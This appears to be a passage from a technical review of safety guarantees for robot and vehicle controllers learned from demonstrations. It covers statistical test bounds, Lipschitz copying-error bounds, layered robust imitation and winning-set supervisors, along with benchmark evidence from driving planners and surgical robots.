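The last column uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, as Hertneck and colleagues did. It bounds the gap between an observed average and the true one, whatever the true one is, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. An exact calculation from their 34,980 runs would have supported a success rate of about 99.8%, instead of 99%, at the same confidence.

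The runs have to be independent. Consecutive time steps from one run are not separate trials, because a policy that is safe at one step is usually safe at the next. Hertneck and colleagues rightly count each whole run as one trial.

The claim also applies only to the conditions from which the engineer drew the runs. Suppose that a policy fails in 2% of runs that start near the edge of the safe set, and never elsewhere. If 1% of the test runs start there, the overall failure rate is 0.02%, and the policy has about a 55% chance of completing 2,995 test runs without a failure. If half the runs start near the edge once the machine is in use, the same policy fails in 1% of runs, and the test result no longer applies. A heavier load, a worn actuator or a new camera can have the same effect. Retraining produces a different policy, which needs its own test runs.

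Repeated testing weakens the claim as well. In Hertneck and colleagues' procedure, a network that fails the check is trained further and tested again. If twenty networks each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. An engineer who reports only the successful test would overstate the evidence. To correct for this, the engineer can fix the number of attempts beforehand and require higher confidence from each.

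A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 runs may be far too high for a safety-critical machine, because a robot that makes 100 runs a day could meet it and still fail every ten days.

### A bound that needs no sampling

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, replace the random test with a worst-case bound on the copying error. They use the *Lipschitz constant* of a function, which is the most that its output can change per unit change of its input. Let L₁ be this constant for the original controller and L₂ for the network. If every state lies within a distance r of some training state, and the network's error on the training states is at most e, then everywhere

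copying error ≤ (L₁ + L₂) r + e

The bound holds because the actions of the original controller and the network differ by at most e at a training state. Between that state and a new one, the original's action can change by at most L₁r and the network's by at most L₂r.

If the demonstrator's gain is 0.7 and the network has L₂ = 0.8 and e = 0.02, r must be at most 0.02 to keep the copying error below 0.05, so 175 evenly spaced training states cover the range from −3.5 to 3.5. This guarantee holds for every state in the range, whatever the distribution of starting states. But the number of training states needed grows quickly with the number of variables, and six variables would require more than 28 trillion at the same spacing.

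To reduce the number of training states needed, Alsmeier and colleagues train the network to match the slope of the original controller as well as its actions. They compute the slope by differentiating the KKT conditions of the original controller's optimisation problem. On a simulated pendulum with 350 training states, matching the slope reduced the network's worst error on those states and its Lipschitz constant, and the network controlled the pendulum more like the original did.

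The bound assumes that the original controller's action changes gradually with the state. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this for nonlinear model predictive control in general. A controller that steers round an obstacle may switch abruptly from steering left to steering right when the car's position shifts by a centimetre. Any continuous copy must then be wrong by at least half the size of that jump somewhere near the switch, however many states it was trained on.

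### Layers that keep the policy near the demonstrator

A cloned policy can leave the demonstrator's path because it copies imperfectly or because the real machine differs from the one in the recordings. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) addresses these two causes in separate layers.

The upper layer is a policy trained by *Taylor series imitation learning*, which matches both the demonstrator's actions and their slope with respect to the state. On the one-number system, this works even if the demonstrator never leaves x = 0, because the slope of the demonstrator's policy there, −0.7, gives the gain directly. An algorithm can supply this slope, but a person can't say how their steering would have changed if the car had been slightly further left.

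The lower layer is an adaptive controller that predicts the next state from the model, compares the prediction with the measurement, and treats the difference as an estimate of the disturbance. It smooths this estimate and subtracts it from the action. If a steady wind adds 0.1 to x at every step, the prediction is off by 0.1 each time, and the controller learns to subtract 0.1 from the action to compensate.

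The guarantee bounds the average distance between the real state and the state that the demonstrator would have reached on the ideal machine:

average distance ≤ copying term + disturbance term

at every moment of the run. The copying term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number n of recordings grows. The disturbance term doesn't depend on the recordings. Gahlawat and colleagues call the design *distributionally robust* because the lower layer's bound covers a whole set of probability distributions of the state, all within a certain distance of the expected one, instead of a single assumed distribution such as a bell curve.

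The assumptions are demanding. Under the demonstrator's control, any two runs of the ideal machine must converge at a known rate, wherever they start. The engineer must also know how fast unmodelled forces and random disturbances can grow with the state. The combined result is based only on the demonstrator's starting states in the training data, not on the whole population they came from.

Gahlawat and colleagues tested the policy in a simulation with four state variables and 20 training runs. It followed the demonstrator well on the ideal machine but became unstable when they added disturbances. With the lower layer, it stayed close to the demonstrator under the same disturbances.

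A bound on the distance from the demonstrator guarantees safety only if the demonstrator stays farther than that from unsafe states. If the demonstrator passes 30 cm from a wall and the bound is 50 cm, the guarantee permits a collision. A bound on the average distance can also hide large deviations. An average of 0.1 units allows a 10% chance, at any given moment, of being 1 unit away. Gahlawat and colleagues also give a high-probability bound, but only for the part of the deviation caused by disturbances.

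Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add explicit limits to the training of the upper layer. For a limit cᵀx ≤ d, they want the predicted next state z to satisfy

cᵀz − d + ‖c‖ρ / √(δ/m) ≤ 0

where ρ is the robustness radius (how far the real distribution of states may be from the predicted one), δ is the acceptable risk and m is the number of limits. The last term on the left is a safety margin. With two limits of 0.8 and ρ = 0.02, an acceptable risk of 10% requires a margin of 0.09. A risk of 1% requires 0.28, which rules out more than a third of the distance from the centre to each limit.

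The method was tested on a simulated drone whose demonstrator flew a circle of radius 0.8. Positions beyond 0.8 in two directions were unsafe, so the demonstrator flew along the edge of the safe region. Policies that only imitated the demonstrator entered the unsafe region, with or without the adaptive layer. The policy with the extra term followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the unsafe region.

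This is the only one of the layered designs that can correct an unsafe demonstrator, but it doesn't guarantee the correction. The limit enters training as a penalty, so the policy may still violate it if the imitation objective outweighs the penalty. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose ρ empirically because computing it requires a policy that training hasn't produced yet. The evidence for the drone's good behaviour is experimental and limited.

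### A supervisor computed from the robot's dynamics

Kumar and colleagues leave the learned motion law unconstrained and put a supervisor underneath it. They divide the possible positions and velocities of the robot's hand into a grid of cells. For each cell and each acceleration in a finite list, a program computes every cell the hand could reach by the next decision, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. The program then works backwards from the goal. It adds a safe cell to the *winning set* if some acceleration leads only to cells already in the set, and repeats this until no more cells qualify.

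In the one-number system, suppose the goal is any x between −0.5 and 0.5. The actuator can bring x into that range in one step if x starts within 1.0 of zero, in two steps if it starts within 1.42, and in three if it starts within 1.76. With more steps, the winning set keeps growing towards 3.5, the edge of the safe set.

While the robot moves, an ordinary controller follows the learned law. Several times a second, the supervisor checks whether the proposed acceleration would keep the hand inside the winning set. If it would not, the supervisor picks an approved acceleration from its table, preferably one that stays close to the learned path.

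Kumar and colleagues compared this with a safety filter based on Lyapunov and barrier functions. A simulated arm traced ten handwriting shapes using motion laws learned by three methods. Most of the 300 trials included obstacles, pushes or both.

| | Supervisor | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a failure | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Collided | 0% | 18.0% |
| Exceeded acceleration limits | 0% | 43.3% |
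| Returned to the learned path | 93.3% | 53.3% |

The filter ran with the settings from its original publication, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Obstacles were present in 217 of the trials. Without the proof, no collisions in that many runs would support only a collision rate below about 1.4%, so any stronger claim has to come from the proof. On a real arm, the supervisor recovered from manual pushes and avoided a virtual obstacle, and the robot's hand stopped within 1 cm of the goal.

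The proof needs no assumption about the demonstrations, because the winning set comes from the robot's dynamics and a map of the obstacles. It does have five conditions:

- the grid accounts for every movement that the modelled hand could make
- the cells marked as safe and as goal represent the real regions correctly
- the arm's actual acceleration stays within the assumed error of the commanded one
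- the map matches the real surroundings
- the safety margin is large enough for the hand and its tool

Staying inside the winning set keeps the goal reachable, but it doesn't guarantee that the hand reaches the goal or even gets nearer to it. In the one-number system, for example, a policy that always holds x at 2 passes the check at every step. A stricter supervisor would require each action to reduce the number of steps left to the goal. In the trials, timeouts were one of the two main causes of failure, and 12 of the 13 failures occurred with motion laws learned by neural networks.

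The other main cause was joint limits. The grid covers only the hand's position and velocity, so the supervisor can approve a movement that would take the elbow past its limit. Adding the joints would make the grid much larger. With 50 divisions per variable, the hand's three positions and three velocities already give about 16 billion cells, and a seven-joint arm has 14 variables.

Moving obstacles add further conditions. On the real arm, the program requested an updated table every 400 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 40 centimetres between requests. If the program finds no winning set in time, the robot may carry on with an uncertified action.

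### What usually lies outside the certificate

Nearly all these proofs assume that the controller has the correct state, perhaps with a small bounded error. Such an error is easy to tolerate. In the one-number system, for example, a measurement error of 0.07 changes the demonstrator's action by about 0.05, which a controller designed for η = 0.05 can tolerate if the copy is otherwise exact. But perception errors often aren't small and bounded. If a camera doesn't detect a pedestrian, the controller receives a state in which the road is empty, and even a certified controller will drive on.

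A controller certified as safe can still fail if the model behind the certificate is wrong. Suppose that a heavier load raises the factor 1.2 to 1.3, but the supervisor still uses the old model and approves x = 3 as safe. Even with a full push at every step, the state then moves to 3.2, 3.46, 3.80 and 4.24, past the breaking point of 4. A design that allowed for disturbances of 0.1 would not have covered this, because at x = 3 the model is already wrong by 0.3 per step. Sampling doesn't reveal the model error if the engineer runs the tests in the same model. Hertneck and colleagues ran all 34,980 of their tests this way, so they tested how well the network copied the original controller, not whether the model described a reactor.

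The engineer can also specify the wrong safe set. If the machine breaks at 3, not at 4 as assumed, a controller proven to stay below 3.5 can still break it. If the safe set is learned from recordings, any errors in it carry over to the proof. These mistakes are hard to catch because the controller satisfies its certificate.

Aviation guidance addresses part of this gap through data requirements. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and set matching requirements for the data. These include the data's origin, accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the training data from the test data. The paper is not binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not fully autonomous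 ones.

Demonstrations don't easily meet such requirements, because recordings of ordinary operation may contain no emergencies. An engineer can add staged or simulated emergencies, but then has to show that the simulator is accurate and that the demonstrator reacted as they would have on the road.

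## Evidence from driving and surgery

Driving is the most thoroughly studied use of learning from demonstration, because companies have recorded a lot of human driving and researchers can rebuild the recorded scenes in simulators. The learned part is usually the *planner*, which sets the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Some tests give the planner the exact positions of other road users, while others give it only what a vision network detects in camera images.

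### Imitation with a safety reward

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested imitation at Waymo, the self-driving company, using over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. To find the difficult segments, they trained a network to predict where one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or a near miss.

Their method combines imitation with reinforcement learning. It looks for the policy π that maximises

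expected total reward + λ × average log π(recorded action)

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is zero unless the car comes within 1 metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, and then it becomes negative. It doesn't mention speed, comfort or traffic rules, which the policy has to pick up from the recordings. In states that the recordings don't cover, the policy depends mainly on the reward.

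Lu and colleagues compared this with three other methods in a simulator. One was plain cloning and another was reinforcement learning alone. The third was closed-loop imitation, which lets the policy drive and trains it to make its runs resemble human ones. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth of the segments:

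| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55% fewer than behavioural cloning. Over all scenarios, it was no better than closed-loop imitation and covered less distance. The reward therefore helped most in scenarios where the recordings were least useful, and imitation alone was adequate for ordinary driving.

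A failure rate of 2.81% per segment means about one failure every six minutes of driving. Some of these failures come from the simulator, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Lu and colleagues inspected 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human had been, although a real driver might have braked. In another seven, the car strayed into another lane or merged badly, which happened in none of the 40 failures they inspected from closed-loop imitation. The combined method's reward contains no penalty for being in the wrong lane.

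### Distance from the human trajectory

The easiest way to test a planner is to measure how far its planned trajectory is from the human driver's. This is an open-loop test, because the car moves to the human's next position whatever the planner proposed, so it can't detect compounding error. It also favours planners that just continue the car's current motion, a form of causal confusion. Finally, it treats errors of the same size alike, although a car half a metre too far right could hit a parked car, while the same error forward on an empty road is harmless.

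Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how well this distance predicts driving performance in *Sequence of Expert*. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from human driving in four cities, which scores planners out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. They trained an imitation planner called Pluto for 25 passes through the data and tested it after each pass. Its trajectories moved closer to the human ones fairly steadily and were closest after pass 24. Its closed-loop score rose and fell during training, and was highest after pass 18 in tests where the other cars reacted to it.

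They then compared four networks that differed only in their random training seed. Within each type of traffic situation, the networks' open-loop scores differed by at most about 2 points, but for some types their closed-loop scores differed by more than 10. Part of this spread may be chance, because each type has at most 100 scenarios and one has only 14. Still, an engineer who looked only at the distance from human trajectories would have had almost no basis for choosing among the four.

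Li and colleagues also report the score for replaying the human's own trajectory, which has zero open-loop error. It scores 93.5 when the other cars replay their recorded movements, but only 80.3 when they react. The human driver was responding to what the other cars did, and would have driven differently if they had moved differently. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 92.1 when the other cars react.

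As a remedy, Li and colleagues alternate between two of the networks at every planning step, so that one may correct the other's mistakes. They report that this raised Pluto's score with reacting traffic from 78.0 to 81.8. However, 78.0 is the score of the network that Pluto's developers published. The four networks that Li and colleagues trained scored between 79.3 and 81.6 individually, so most of the gain came from a luckier training run.

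In 39 scenarios with replayed traffic, exactly one of two Pluto networks had a collision. Alternating between the networks prevented collisions in all but nine of these scenarios, but caused them in four others that both networks had handled safely. Similarly, in an earlier example, alternating between two sound demonstrators made a deviation grow.

### Closed-loop training on human trajectories

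Distance from the human trajectory is more useful as a reward for a planner that drives the car itself, as in the closed-loop training by Canevaro and colleagues. The main part of their reward at each step is

exp(−α d / (s + ε))

where d is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, s is how far the human moved during the step, α sets how strict the reward is, and ε prevents division by zero when the human is standing still. Dividing by s allows larger deviations at higher speeds. A second term rewards matching the human's speed. The run ends with a penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path.

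Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways and tested it on nuPlan:

| Training method | Other cars replay their movements | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL, which learns a reward from the recordings | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Lu and colleagues' combined method | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for staying near the human trajectory | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The best earlier imitation planner, Flow Planner, scored 90.4 with replayed traffic and 83.3 with reacting traffic. On a second set of scenarios with replayed traffic, the new planner scored 86.4 and Flow Planner scored 89.9. The improvement over earlier planners therefore appears only when the other cars react.

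The difference between 32.4 and 86.5 also exaggerates the benefit of closed-loop training, because cloning worked unusually badly with this small network. Well-developed cloned planners score between about 77 and 83 with reacting traffic. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their training to the networks of three such planners, the scores rose by 1.3, 5.3 and 3.3 points. They also had to change the networks' inputs and outputs, so the training may not account for all of these gains.

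The reward still preserves the drivers' systematic errors. Canevaro and colleagues found that the remaining failures included late braking, overshot turns and missed gaps in traffic, though they don't attribute these to the drivers. They also note that nobody has fully shown that planners trained on object positions in a simulator work as well in a real car.

### Hand-written planners with exact information

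On nuPlan, planners with hand-written rules remain hard to beat. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, built a rule-based planner, RAD, and a learned one, LAD, which uses a small language model and can explain its decisions in words. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested sixteen planners assembled from textbook methods. The table compares some of these with earlier planners. In every test, the other cars react to the planner's car, and the planner receives exact object positions and a detailed map.

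| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on this benchmark | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| RAD | Rules | – | 80.5 |
| Flow Planner | Cloning | 83.3 | 70.4 |
| LAD | Cloning with language | – | 70.8 |
| Canevaro and colleagues' planner | Closed-loop imitation | 86.5 | 74.5 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Cloning and rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

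The hard scenarios are ones that PDM-Closed handled badly, so they put it at a disadvantage. Ghosh and colleagues found that many of these scenarios need no subtle judgement. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and it chooses its possible paths only once, at the start. RAD can change lanes, looks for new paths at every step, and includes several smaller changes. Together these changes raised the score by more than 5 points.

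On InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles and extra road users to nuPlan scenes, the rule-based planner RAD scored 72 and the learned planner LAD scored 40. Combining them gave 74, so the learned planner added little. RAD still uses demonstrations, however, because its candidate manoeuvres include typical human trajectories from the recordings. It uses its rules to choose among the candidates, so it can draw on human driving without assuming that the human's choice was right.

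Rule-based planners have an advantage in these tests that they would not have on the road. PDM-Closed and RAD rank their candidates with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring. Look's planners use their own cost functions and still come close to PDM-Closed on the ordinary scenarios, so this resemblance can't fully explain the rule-based planners' results. The planners are also given exact object positions and the map, which may matter more, because a rule about keeping clear of a pedestrian works only if the planner knows where the pedestrian is.

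### Replacing only the planner

Look therefore also ran the textbook planners on the output of UniAD's learned vision system. UniAD detects objects in camera images, forecasts their movements, marks the drivable road and then plans a trajectory with a learned planner. Look replaced only the planner. The textbook planners received UniAD's detections, forecasts and road outlines, with no map, and sent their trajectories to the same low-level controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

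Each textbook planner combines a way of choosing a path with a way of choosing the movement along it or near it. The four path methods are:

- the reference line, which follows the road and ignores obstacles
- A\*, which searches a grid for the cheapest way round stationary obstacles
- hybrid A\*, which considers the car's heading as well, so that the path has no turns too tight for the car
- RRT\*, which builds a tree of randomly sampled paths

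The four movement methods are:

- a lattice, which tries many ready-made curves and speeds and takes the cheapest one without a collision
- optimisation, which adjusts steering and acceleration over the next 3 seconds from several initial guesses
- a speed search, which keeps the path fixed and chooses only how fast to follow it
- a dynamic window, which considers only the speeds and turning rates that the car can reach within half a second

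The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts additional cars. Its score, out of 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by a rating for safety and comfort. Look had tuned the textbook planners on another dataset and changed nothing for this test. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and the textbook planners scored as follows:

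| Path method | Lattice | Optimisation | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat the learned planner and seven did worse. Six of the wins and two of the losses were by more than two standard errors. Picking the best planner after the test favours the textbook side, but luck is unlikely to explain the result, because the winner led by 9.7 points, about seven standard errors, and the runner-up uses the same optimisation method. However, these standard errors are too small because the scenarios are variations on a smaller number of scenes.

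These results give another reason to distrust distance from the human trajectory as a measure of planner quality. On the tuning dataset, A\* with a dynamic window averaged 1.34 metres from the human trajectory, and the reference line with a lattice averaged 0.74 metres. Yet A\* with a dynamic window scored slightly higher in HUGSIM, at 35.7 compared with 34.9.

The best planner's advantage depended strongly on what the inserted car did:

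| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Hybrid A\* with optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. Both used the same detections, but a textbook planner must treat a detected obstacle as something to avoid, whereas a learned planner tends to avoid it only if it learned to in training. When a car steered at the vehicle, UniAD didn't forecast the turn. The textbook planner did no better because it checked its trajectory against the same wrong forecast.

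In all, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these, which shows that the vision system supplied enough information to avoid the crash. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car. Look can't establish whether the planners or the vision system caused those crashes, because the experiment didn't include runs with the true object positions. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner hit no car but didn't complete the route.

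The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's planner, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second compared with 3.5, but this caution doesn't seem to explain its gain. The gain averaged only 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower over the first four seconds, compared with 14.6 where the two speeds were nearly equal. All sixteen textbook planners had fewer collisions per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route, so caution seems to explain the lower collision rates of the weaker ones.

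The comparison doesn't show that textbook planners beat learned ones in general. UniAD dates from 2023, and a 2026 model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. WA-JEPA uses its own perception, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from better planning. The simulator also inserts only cars and doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may favour a planner that swerves round obstacles.

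### Correcting a learned plan

An engineer can also keep the learned planner and correct its output. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* for VAD, a learned planner that works from camera images. Their program takes VAD's 3-second plan and searches for better ones from eight starting points, such as following VAD's plan, braking or swerving. It scores plans higher for progress and lower for closeness to other road users. It then rejects every plan that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position. If no plan is left, the car follows the centre of its route.

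A forward radar, which VAD doesn't have, provides a separate check. When the car is closing in on something d metres ahead, its speed v must satisfy

0.4v + v²/8 ≤ d − 2

The first term is the distance covered in a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, and the second is the braking distance at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The formula leaves a gap of 2 metres. At a distance of 20 metres, it allows a speed of 10.5 metres per second.

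On 220 simulated routes, these corrections improved every main result:

| | VAD alone | VAD with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.26 | 55.89 |
| Share of route completed | 55.69% | 71.51% |
| Routes driven successfully | 20.91% | 28.64% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 |

The routes contain many staged hazards, so the collision rates say little about ordinary traffic. Even so, the corrected planner still failed on more than two thirds of the routes. Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn on 36 of the routes to find out what each contributed:

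| Version | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the reward for progress | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the clearance check | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| Without the radar limit and new braking rule | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

The version without a reward for progress had the fewest collisions, but largely because it often stood still and may never have reached the hazard. An engineer who judged these systems by collisions alone would choose this version. The last row also shows that some of the improvement comes from the radar and the braking rule rather than better planning.

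The clearance check relies on VAD's forecasts, and Hu and colleagues say it is not a formal safety certificate. The check uses only the most likely forecast for each road user. When they required clearance from every forecast with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable plan rose from 11% to 23%. The system is also currently too slow for a real car. VAD takes 132 milliseconds per step and the corrections add another 100. In those 232 milliseconds, a car at 10 metres per second travels 2.3 metres. The simulator pauses during computation, so the results don't include the effect of this delay.

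Hu and colleagues tried the same corrections on two other planners, with only 11 routes each. For one of them, DriveTransformer, collisions fell from 20 to 5, but the share of the route completed also fell, from 85% to 71%.

### Learning from surgeons

Surgical robots have far fewer demonstrations to learn from. *SurgVIL* (2026) calls data collection the central bottleneck and tries to use existing surgical videos. Earlier systems, the Surgical Robot Transformer and its successor SRT-H, learned manipulation tasks on the da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon operates remotely. Their policies take images as input and output movements relative to an instrument's current position, so a constant error in the measured position matters less than it would if the policies commanded absolute positions.

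The da Vinci surgical robot records the surgeon's movements automatically, but surgeons still do most keyhole operations by hand, and the only record of those is the endoscope video. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a small logger that attaches to the surgeon's ordinary instruments and records their state in sync with the video. The researchers used these recordings to train a two-armed robot to remove an appendix, without collecting any training demonstrations on the robot, and then ran it in a living body.

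They don't claim full autonomy. A vision network was supposed to recognise which phase the operation had reached, but it stopped working with the robot's endoscope, so the surgeon selected the phase. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could carry out the movements within a phase, not whether it could decide when to move on. That decision is critical for safety, because cutting the appendix before closing off its base would be dangerous however precisely the robot made the cut.

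A less ambitious use is to have the robot assist the surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates several policies for suture following, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon stitches. The surgeon can respond at once if the robot pulls too hard. The paper reports that general-purpose methods can learn this task from a modest number of demonstrations on inexpensive hardware. It also describes a live trial with a surgeon as initial evidence that the approach is practical, though one trial can't establish reliability.

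Recovery from errors is particularly hard to demonstrate in surgery. An engineer can stage a misplaced grasp with a peg, but can't ask a surgeon to tear a patient's blood vessel so that a robot can learn to stop the bleeding. Recording surgeons on tissue outside the body avoids the danger, but such tissue has no blood supply of its own, so the recordings don't show how a surgeon deals with a real bleed.
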